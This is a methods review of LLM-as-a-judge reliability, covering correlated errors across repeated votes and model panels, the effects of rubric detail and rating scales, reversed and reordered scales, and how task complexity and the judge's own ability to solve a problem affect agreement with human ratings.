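Repeated runs of the same judge share most of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges by having them vote several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The error correlation between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

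The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge does worse than guessing, so a majority of independent votes would have been even less accurate. Across the judges, predictions that allowed for the correlation between votes were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the actual accuracy on LLMBar, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 points.

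Repeating a judgment makes the verdict more reproducible. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single run matched the judge's majority over 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. Even 50 runs were not enough for the most closely contested questions. More runs bring the result closer to the judge's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

### Averaging over wordings

Using several wordings should help more than repeating one, because it also averages out the effects of the wording. Subasic and colleagues report Pearson correlations with human ratings for three datasets, shown in the table. UPHELD tests whether two texts contain the same information, and LLM-Arena consists of chatbot answers.

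| | Original wording | Most common of five scores | Mean of five scores | Majority score, other items dropped | Majority score, mean for other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favour keeping a score only when more than half of the wordings agree on it. This gives the highest correlations, but largely because it drops the items on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest. On tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of items had no majority. Using the mean for those items instead of dropping them removed the advantage over a plain mean on two of the three datasets.

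The plain mean is the better choice when every item needs a score. Using the most common score worked much less well, which suggests that part of the mean's gain comes from its finer scale, as with G-Eval's probability-weighted score. Subasic and colleagues did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so it is unclear how much varying the wording contributed.

A small experiment in *JudgeMoE* was less encouraging. Liu and colleagues started with two models and added two more prompts for each, making six judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.405 to 0.388. One of the new prompts was much worse than the original, so this may show only that people should test each wording before averaging it in.

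### Panels of different models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether different models make different mistakes. It used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct verdict for each of 1,000 items was the one most common among 100 human annotators.

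The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Ambiguous items explain only a small part of the result. Some items may have no clear answer, so the judges' shared "errors" on them could be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the estimate, and having the judges reason first lowered it to 1.94.

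The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Finding the best member requires human labels, but someone who has them may do better using that judge alone than paying for all nine.

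Stronger models can have even more errors in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three together are worth 1.41 effective votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were worth about 3.5. But by majority vote on pairs from RewardBench, the three strong models reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for the ten weak judges. Effective votes measure how much a panel adds to its individual members, so a panel with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate.

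Mixing strong and weak models had uneven results. A panel of six strong and five small judges was equivalent to 3.83 votes on RewardBench but was less accurate than the three strong models, at 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. In one category of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it counted each pair once.

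Panels can still help when the software learns how much weight to give each judge. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues combined six small judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.78. With equal weights, the panel's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge. A small network trained on human ratings to choose weights for each text raised the panel's correlation to 0.383. Over a larger set of 16 tests, the panel with learned weights beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039.

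These gains depend on which judges are in the panel. On one translation test, the six judges together had a correlation of only 0.04 with human ratings, and keeping two of them raised it to 0.16. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested judges on debate speeches and found that combining three weak models improved the result by 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that averaging five judges brought their scores closer to human ones. But where the judges shared a standard of quality that differed from people's, adding more judges only brought the average closer to that shared standard.

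## Rubric detail and the rating scale: how they shift scores

Replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym shouldn't change a judge's scores. But adding detail to the rubric or changing the rating scale can change what the judge measures, so some of the resulting shift may be justified. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied rubric detail and the rating scale for ten recent models and compared the effects with that of switching models.

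### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

All ten judges were reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They rated 501 sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is) and 521 others for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence on the same scale. In a separate task, the judges marked answers to 600 exam questions as correct or incorrect.

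The shortest rating prompt gave little more than the task and the scale. The medium prompt added fuller instructions and three examples. The long prompt also explained each score, listed principles and steps, and gave more examples. The scales ran from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3, from 0 to 1 with two decimals, and from 0 to 100. Combining the models, prompts and scales gives 120 judge designs for each quality. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the human scale, so that a score s on a scale from a to b becomes

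1 + 6(s − a)/(b − a).

The average design had a bias of 0.11 points in one direction or the other, which is small on a seven-point scale. The mean absolute error, in which positive and negative errors cannot cancel out, was 0.49. TextBlob, a simple program that scores sentiment from word lists and rules, had a bias of 0.02 but a mean absolute error of 1.46. The judges' mean absolute error on the same task was 0.37.

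The table shows the average size of the bias and the mean absolute error for each scale.

| Scale | Sentiment, bias | Sentiment, error | Toxicity, bias | Toxicity, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

### The trouble with −3 to 3

The scales from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7 both have seven points, and they gave almost the same results for sentiment. For toxicity, judges using the scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences as more toxic than people did. Changing only the scale moved one toxicity judge's bias by 0.93 points, the largest shift from any single design choice.

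Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this happens because judges read the zero in the middle of the scale as "neutral". A neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale, but a harmless sentence belongs at the bottom of a toxicity scale. If a judge gives it a 0 instead of a −3, the converted score is 4 instead of 1. Making this mistake on one sentence in ten would produce a bias of 0.3, about what they measured. The long prompt, which explained every score, mostly removed the problem.

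The two finer scales had the smallest errors, but partly because their scores can fall closer to the human averages. The average of ten or fifteen human ratings is usually a fraction, such as 3.4, and a judge that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot give that score. If the human averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect judge that rounded to the nearest whole number would be off by 0.25 on average.

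### Prompt detail, models and panels of three

Adding detail to the prompt barely reduced the average error for sentiment ratings, from 0.39 with the shortest prompt to 0.36 with the longest. For toxicity, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity (an alpha of 0.68, against 0.86 for sentiment), so a judge had more to gain from information about how they used the scale. The examples may have helped more than the longer instructions, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences on which the raters largely agreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally recommend short prompts, but their toxicity results are a good reason to make an exception for subjective qualities.

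They also conclude that the choice of model matters most. This holds for sentiment, where changing the model moved the bias by 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.06 for the scale and 0.05 for the prompt. For toxicity, the scale had the largest effect, at 0.19 points against 0.15 for the model. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale reduces the effect of changing scales to 0.07, which leaves the model with the largest effect.

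No model agreed best with people under every prompt and scale. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ninth out of ten in two others. The models were close enough that small shifts could reorder them, but comparing judges with only one prompt and one scale could still easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which is best.

Averaging three judges built on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, cut the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three judges used the same prompt and scale, the cuts were 28% and 19%. If the three biases were independent and centred on zero, averaging would cut the bias by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%, so 37% and 35% are fairly close to the ideal. Averaging helps because some models tend to rate high and others low, and these tendencies cancel. The panels did not necessarily make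 35% fewer mistakes on individual sentences, where models often share their errors. The second judge brought the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little.

### How accuracy can hold while leniency moves

Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer. The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. On average, their verdicts were 96.5% accurate.

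Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. The table breaks down the errors, with counts worked out from the published error totals and leniency rates.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongful passes | Wrongful fails | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Medium | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it changes little when one kind falls and the other rises. The long prompt led to 81 fewer wrongful passes and 150 more wrongful fails than the short prompt, a net increase of 69 errors, or only 0.6% of the verdicts. Leniency is a share of the errors alone, which numbered only a few hundred, so the same changes lowered it by 29 percentage points.

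For estimating the share of correct answers, the balance between wrongful passes and wrongful fails matters more than the total number of errors. With the short prompt, the judges made 254 more wrongful passes than wrongful fails, which overstated the share of correct answers by 2.1 percentage points. With the long prompt, they made more errors overall but overstated the share by only 0.2 points.

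The long prompt was stricter partly because it required the judge to check the reasoning behind an answer and to fail the whole answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. An answer that reaches the right number through a faulty step might therefore correctly pass under the short prompt and correctly fail under the long one. On 124 questions where nearly all designs agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra made one error with the short prompt and 41 with the long one, all of them wrongful fails. Some of these may be correct applications of the stricter rule.

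Whether they count as errors depends on how Vaugrante and Hagendorff decided which verdicts were right. The majority verdict counted as correct when at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on a question, and only a third of the designs used the long prompt. This method also kept the average accuracy from falling below 90%. All designs agreed on 429 questions, so every judge got those right by definition, and at least 90% of the verdicts on the 124 near-unanimous questions had to be right. The true figure may still be close to 96.5%, since comparing an answer with a known correct one is fairly easy.

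A person settled the remaining 47 questions, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call ambiguous. The judges were right on 64.4% of these. Switching models changed 36.5% of the verdicts on these questions, compared with 4.1% overall. Part of this gap results from how ambiguous questions were defined, because a question counted as ambiguous only if the judges disagreed about it.

Reducing the judges' reasoning effort made little difference. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at the default setting, and leniency was 66.9% and 69.2%. The choice of judge model mattered far more, with leniency ranging from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the least accurate judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from another Gemini model, but the experiment cannot separate this from general leniency because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers.

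### The case for a scale from 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six datasets, whose subjects included summaries, chatbot answers, toxicity and moral choices.

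They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance).

Here the two "raters" are the average of the twelve people and the average of the six models. A constant error in the models' scores adds to the rater variance and so lowers the ICC, though it would not change an ordinary correlation. The table also shows how reliable each group's average was, and the mean absolute error as a fraction of the scale.

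| Scale | People and models (ICC) | Error | People alone (ICC) | Models alone (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0 to 5 scale performed best overall, narrowly ahead of 0 to 100, but the best scale varied by dataset. A scale of 0 to 10 worked best for chatbot answers from MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 worked best for judging sentence similarity. With 25 items from each dataset, chance could easily explain some of these differences.

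The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale may also come from the human raters, who were least reliable on that scale, while the models were most reliable on it. Most of the drop in human reliability was among the six men, whose ICC with each other was 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale but 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while the women's stayed at about 0.93. With only six men, one who used the scale differently could have caused much of their drop.

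This study and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conflict less than they seem to. Li, Zhao and colleagues changed the scale for people and models together, and allowed fractions on every scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings at 1 to 7 and had the judges answer in whole numbers on all but one scale, so a finer scale reduced rounding errors. Once judges can answer 3.4 on a short scale, a long one has less to offer. Neither study supports a rule that one scale is best for every task. (A long scale also does less than one might expect if the judge sticks to round numbers, as GPT-4o did on a 99-point scale.)

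Comparing ICCs across datasets requires care because they can differ widely even when the models' errors are about the same size. On SummEval, the error relative to human scores was 0.100 on the scale from 0 to 5, and the ICC was 0.582. For sentence similarity, the error was 0.102, but the ICC was 0.905. SummEval's ICC is probably lower because its summaries are similar in quality, so the same errors obscure more of the real differences between them.

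A judge's scores on one scale do not convert reliably to another. Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each model's scores from the three scales to the same range and found an average ICC of 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement is random variation. Even so, a team that switches from a ten-point to a five-point scale should rescore its old texts instead of halving the old scores.

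### Reversed numbers, letters and the order of the rubric

The numbers on a scale are labels for descriptions, so a judge that follows its rubric should choose the same descriptions even if 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions unchanged. They converted the reversed scores back (6 minus the score on a five-point scale) and compared them with the originals. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues in their study of rewording, they measured the loss of agreement against repeat agreement.

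Across seven judges and five datasets, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 80.8% of the time when it was reversed, a loss of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave the same score 81.9% of the time when the scale was reversed, but only 86.2% of the time when it stayed the same, so its loss was 4 points. GPT-4o-mini had the largest loss on this dataset, at 25 points.

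The larger of two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion parameters, lost more agreement than the one with 27 billion on four of the five datasets. People would probably make some mistakes with a reversed scale too, and the experiment had no human comparison. Still, the results are a good reason to avoid scales on which 1 is the best score, especially when ranking systems. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of 2,780 model answers with a separate rubric for each task, GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the same systems on the normal and reversed scales had a Kendall correlation of only 0.286.

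Scoring in both directions and averaging raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by 0.01 to 0.02. Some of this gain probably comes from the half points that averaging creates, which break ties. Scoring in both directions also doubles the number of calls, so it is hard to recommend over using the normal direction alone.

Smaller changes to the layout also affect scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o then gave 16% to 28% of answers a different score, depending on the change and the dataset. They didn't run the original prompt twice for comparison, so the effect of the layout is probably smaller than these figures. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini changed 6% of its scores on BiGGen-Bench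 when given the same prompt twice at temperature 0.

On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.567 with the usual layout and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the others. As with rewording, many individual scores changed while overall agreement stayed about the same.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as letter grades or descending order, and advise against random order, but their results are too mixed to support such a rule. Letter grades lowered GPT-4o's Spearman correlation on three of four datasets, and GPT-4o's best result on BiGGen-Bench came from random order. Roman numerals changed more than half of Qwen3-32B's scores on one dataset. The layout is worth testing for a particular judge, but there is no reason to expect an unusual one to help.

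*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats choosing a score as a multiple-choice question in which each score description is an option. It finds that the order of the descriptions matters because judges favour certain positions on the list, and that the favoured positions differ between models. It proposes scoring each text several times, reordering the descriptions so that every score appears equally often in every position. The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt covers several. G-Eval avoids this problem by judging one criterion at a time.

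### When the judge and the raters have different rubrics

A judge can follow its rubric perfectly and still disagree with people who used a different rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) therefore treats one model with two rubrics as two separate evaluators. It proposes testing the model and rubric together and, if the judge makes mistakes, editing the rubric and testing again.

G-Eval's fluency prompt differs from the instructions for SummEval's raters in both scale and criteria. Its scale stops at 3 and theirs at 5, so any summary that the experts gave a 5 scores at least two points too low. Converting scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 5 would remove this limit, but the judge's whole-number scores would still have only three possible values, and a summary that deserves a 4 would have to get a 3 or a 5. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, could recover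 some of the values in between.

Rescaling scores cannot fix a difference in criteria, because it does not change the order in which summaries rank. If one rubric takes marks off for dull word choice and the other only for broken sentences, a dull but correct summary would rank low under the first and high under the second. Such a difference may be why Chiang and Lee found that the faulty prompt lowered GPT-3.5's agreement with people when the model analysed the summary first.

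They changed the scale and the criteria together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that the criteria matter more. Their judges agreed slightly better with human ratings from 1 to 7 when they scored from 0 to 100 than when they used the human scale. A different range is therefore not necessarily harmful, as long as the descriptions match and the scores are converted, so using the raters' definitions should take priority over using their range.

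### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge's verdicts can be predicted without seeing the answers they are meant to be based on. It uses HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians wrote specific requirements. Four models answered the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each requirement. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the requirement alone.

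The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88 for the four models' answers. Guessing would give 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, since always predicting the more common verdict was right 76% to 89% of the time. Requirements that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and contained "not" and "fails" more often. The classifier also beat guessing on a smaller set of requirements for research reports.

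This does not show that the judge ignored the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. For example, more answers will fail if they must name a particular drug and its correct starting dose than if they must suggest seeing a doctor. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would follow this pattern, and a classifier could learn it from the text of the requirements. To show bias, researchers would need to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers and find that a requirement's wording predicts the judge's mistakes. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

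They also ran two more direct tests. In the first, another model wrote two answers to each of 493 questions, one meant to meet a requirement and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, so the judge did use the answers, though it did not use them well.

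The second test reversed the requirement but kept the answer the same. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Most of the unchanged verdicts were fails under both versions, which is not always a mistake. If "recommends a low dose" becomes "recommends a high dose", an answer that mentions no dose should fail both. A clean test would need strict opposites, such as "mentions a dose" and "does not mention a dose", so that every answer meets exactly one.

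Both tests used only Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. It is small and much less capable than current models, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the judges most people would choose today.

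## Why reliability differs between simple and complex tasks

Even with the model, prompt and scale fixed, a judge agrees with people much more closely on some tasks than on others. The usual explanation is task complexity, which covers at least four different problems. People may disagree about the right answer. The judge may have to choose among many scores instead of answering yes or no, may be unable to solve the problem it is grading, or may have to check the text against a lot of other material.

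These problems don't always occur together. A question that most experts can't answer can be easy to grade if the judge has the correct answer, while two careful readers can disagree about whether a one-line reply is interesting.

### G-Eval's results by task

G-Eval's correlation with human ratings varied widely between tasks in its 2023 results. The table shows the correlations Liu and colleagues report for dialogue and for the factual consistency of two kinds of news summary.

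| | GPT-3.5, Spearman | GPT-4, Spearman | GPT-3.5, Pearson | GPT-4, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| Consistency (QAGS-CNN) | 0.516 | 0.685 | 0.477 | 0.631 |
| Consistency (QAGS-XSum) | 0.406 | 0.537 | 0.211 | 0.558 |

As a judge, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on dialogue but did much worse at checking whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles. The XSum summaries are highly abstractive (they reword the article's content), so a judge can't check them by looking for matching sentences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the dialogue set is relatively easy and that judging consistency depends on the model's capacity.

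The results support the point about consistency, but it is less clear that abstractive summaries were especially difficult. GPT-3.5's Pearson correlation was lower than GPT-4's by 0.35 on XSum and 0.15 on the other set, while its Spearman correlation was lower by 0.13 on XSum and 0.17 on the other set. A few extreme scores may have reduced GPT-3.5's Pearson correlation on XSum, since they affect Pearson more than Spearman, which uses only ranks.

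It is also odd to call the dialogue set easy when neither model's correlation with the human ratings reached 0.6. Noise in those ratings explains only a little of the shortfall.

### When people disagree

If researchers average the scores of n raters, and the scores of any two raters have a correlation of r, then a judge that knew the true quality of every text would still have a correlation with the average of only

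√[nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)],

assuming that the raters' errors are independent. For Topical-Chat's three raters, who agreed least on naturalness (r = 0.49), the limit is √(1.47/1.98), or 0.86. Both GPT models were far below it, so they had plenty of room to differ.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets. For datasets where several people had rated each item, it also estimated how well one person's ratings agreed with the pooled ratings. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the best model on average.

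| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue (Persona Chat) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Inferential strategies | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety ratings (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

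A judge can exceed the figure in the last column, which Bavaresco and colleagues call an upper bound, because one person's ratings are noisier than the pool's. GPT-4o did so on recipes. Disagreement among people explains some of the poor results, such as the one for safety, where human agreement and GPT-4o's score were both at their lowest. But it can't explain why GPT-4o reached only 0.42 on inferential strategies, where people agreed perfectly.

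The negative kappa for safety is strange, since guessing would give about 0. All six models with enough valid answers had negative values on DICES-990. Models sometimes refused to rate these texts, but refusals don't explain the negative values, because Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, which moves kappa towards 0 and not below it. The models may have applied a different standard of safety from the raters, or the prompt may not have matched the labels.

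*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows more directly, in a smaller test, how human disagreement affects a judge. Four people labelled chatbot replies as correct, incorrect or erroneous. On the 38 complete replies, their average kappa with one another was 0.63. The judge's kappa was 0.70 against their majority label and 0.93 on the replies where all four agreed. Most of the judge's apparent errors were therefore on replies that the four people disagreed about, though 38 replies are too few for a precise estimate.

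Some language-model judges do badly even when people agree with one another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 replies, and the average correlation between raters was 0.967. Because they agreed so closely, noise in their ratings can't explain much of their disagreement with the two small language-model judges the paper tested.

### More possible scores, more ways to miss

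*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The judges mostly answered yes or no on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and gave scores from 1 to 6 on Persuade, a set of school essays. A model altered the texts, for example by paraphrasing them, and the researchers counted how often each judge gave the correct score for the altered text.

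The judges gave the expected score much less often on the essays, and Dev and colleagues conclude that reliability falls on scales with several levels. But guessing gives the expected score half the time on a yes-or-no question and only one time in six on this essay scale. The table's last column corrects for guessing as kappa does, using the four judges' average.

| | Expected score given | Right by guessing | Corrected |
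|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (2 verdicts) | 70.4% | 50% | 0.41 |
| HarmBench (2 verdicts) | 64.8% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Persuade (6 scores) | 47.9% | 16.7% | 0.37 |

After the correction, the essay result falls between the two safety results. The set of alterations differed somewhat between benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but most of the drop seems to come from having more scores to choose from. (Bellibatlu and colleagues found something similar when they merged a five-point coherence scale into two levels.)

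The judges' mistakes on the essays were also often small. In a test with essays written to fit each score level, the judges' scores had Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the intended scores and differed from them by 0.23 to 0.48 points on average. These correlations overstate the judges' reliability, because essays that range from terrible to excellent are easy to rank.

Newer work also suggests that a graded scale need not be a serious problem. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's graded score was within one level of the pooled score of five experts on 98.5% of 135 items. The judge's kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs of experts. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so small disagreements hardly lower it. It is therefore a suitable measure when approximate scores are enough,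 but not when everything above a fixed cut-off passes.

### Formatting and paraphrase

Dev and colleagues also conclude that formatting changes, such as extra blank lines, reduce reliability more than paraphrases do, though neither should affect the score. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected score, with the three formatting tests combined.

| | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
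|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Changed formatting | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Reversed meaning | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Comparing reformatted text with identical copies is a fairer test of formatting than comparing it with paraphrased text. The judges did worse on reformatted text than on paraphrased text in both HarmBench and Persuade. On Persuade, however, they did slightly better on reformatted essays than on unchanged ones, so the low score there doesn't show that formatting hurt performance. HarmBench is the only benchmark where formatting clearly lowered performance and paraphrasing didn't. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered performance far more than formatting did.

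Each test used only about ten texts, so one text can move a judge's result by ten points. The experiment is a good reason to test a judge on reformatted text, but it is too small to show that formatting generally matters more than wording.

The results on the reversed texts are more worrying, and they show that a judge can be unreliable even on a yes-or-no question. A model had rewritten each reply to change the correct verdict, and on FORTRESS the judges gave the new verdict only half the time.

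### Problems the judge cannot solve

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus. This largely rules out human disagreement as an explanation for differences between the judges' grades and the human ones.

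Five of the six models then served as judges, picking the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The table shows their kappa with the experts, depending on whether the judge had solved the question itself and whether the prompt included an expert's answer.

| | Solved, no reference | Not solved, no reference | Solved, with reference | Not solved, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
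| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at assessing answers to questions it had answered incorrectly itself. Adding an expert's answer to the prompt raised GPT-4o's kappa on such questions from 0.30 to 0.83. The judges mainly lacked the knowledge of which answer was right. They could read the answers well enough, even though these questions are probably harder in general and their answers might be longer or more difficult to follow. With a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, did better on the questions it had failed than GPT-4o did without one on the questions GPT-4o had failed.

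GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it marked single answers as correct or incorrect. Without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on questions it had not. With a reference answer, these rose to 0.59 and 0.81.

People also find hard questions easier to grade when they have the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers without specialised legal expertise graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A language-model judge agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all its errors were wrongful fails (10.8% of answers, compared with 0.9% for wrongful passes). It sometimes failed answers that were correct but not very specific. In those cases it disagreed with the researchers about how complete an answer must be, not about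 the law. Similarly, the judges that graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam using the answer key were 96.5% accurate.

Experts can also supply a checklist instead of a complete answer. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), judges assess long pieces of legal research against yes-or-no requirements written by attorneys. GPT-5.4's kappa with the attorneys' majority verdict was 0.715, and it fell only to 0.705 when the researchers excluded four questions with nearly uniform verdicts. This was a mild test of difficulty, since 308 of the 341 comparisons remained. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, gives the attorneys' kappa with one another as 0.64. It also reports a study of Korean bar-exam essays in which the judge's correlation with attorneys' scores was about 0.8 overall and 0.7 on the hard items, so a written rubric does not remove all the difficulty.

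### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* around the same idea. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style do little to show which is correct.

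Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets a pair right if it picks the correct answer at least once and never picks the wrong one. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, which Tan and colleagues describe as slightly better than random guessing. That description is a little harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. A judge that picked one answer at random and kept it in both orders would score about 50%.

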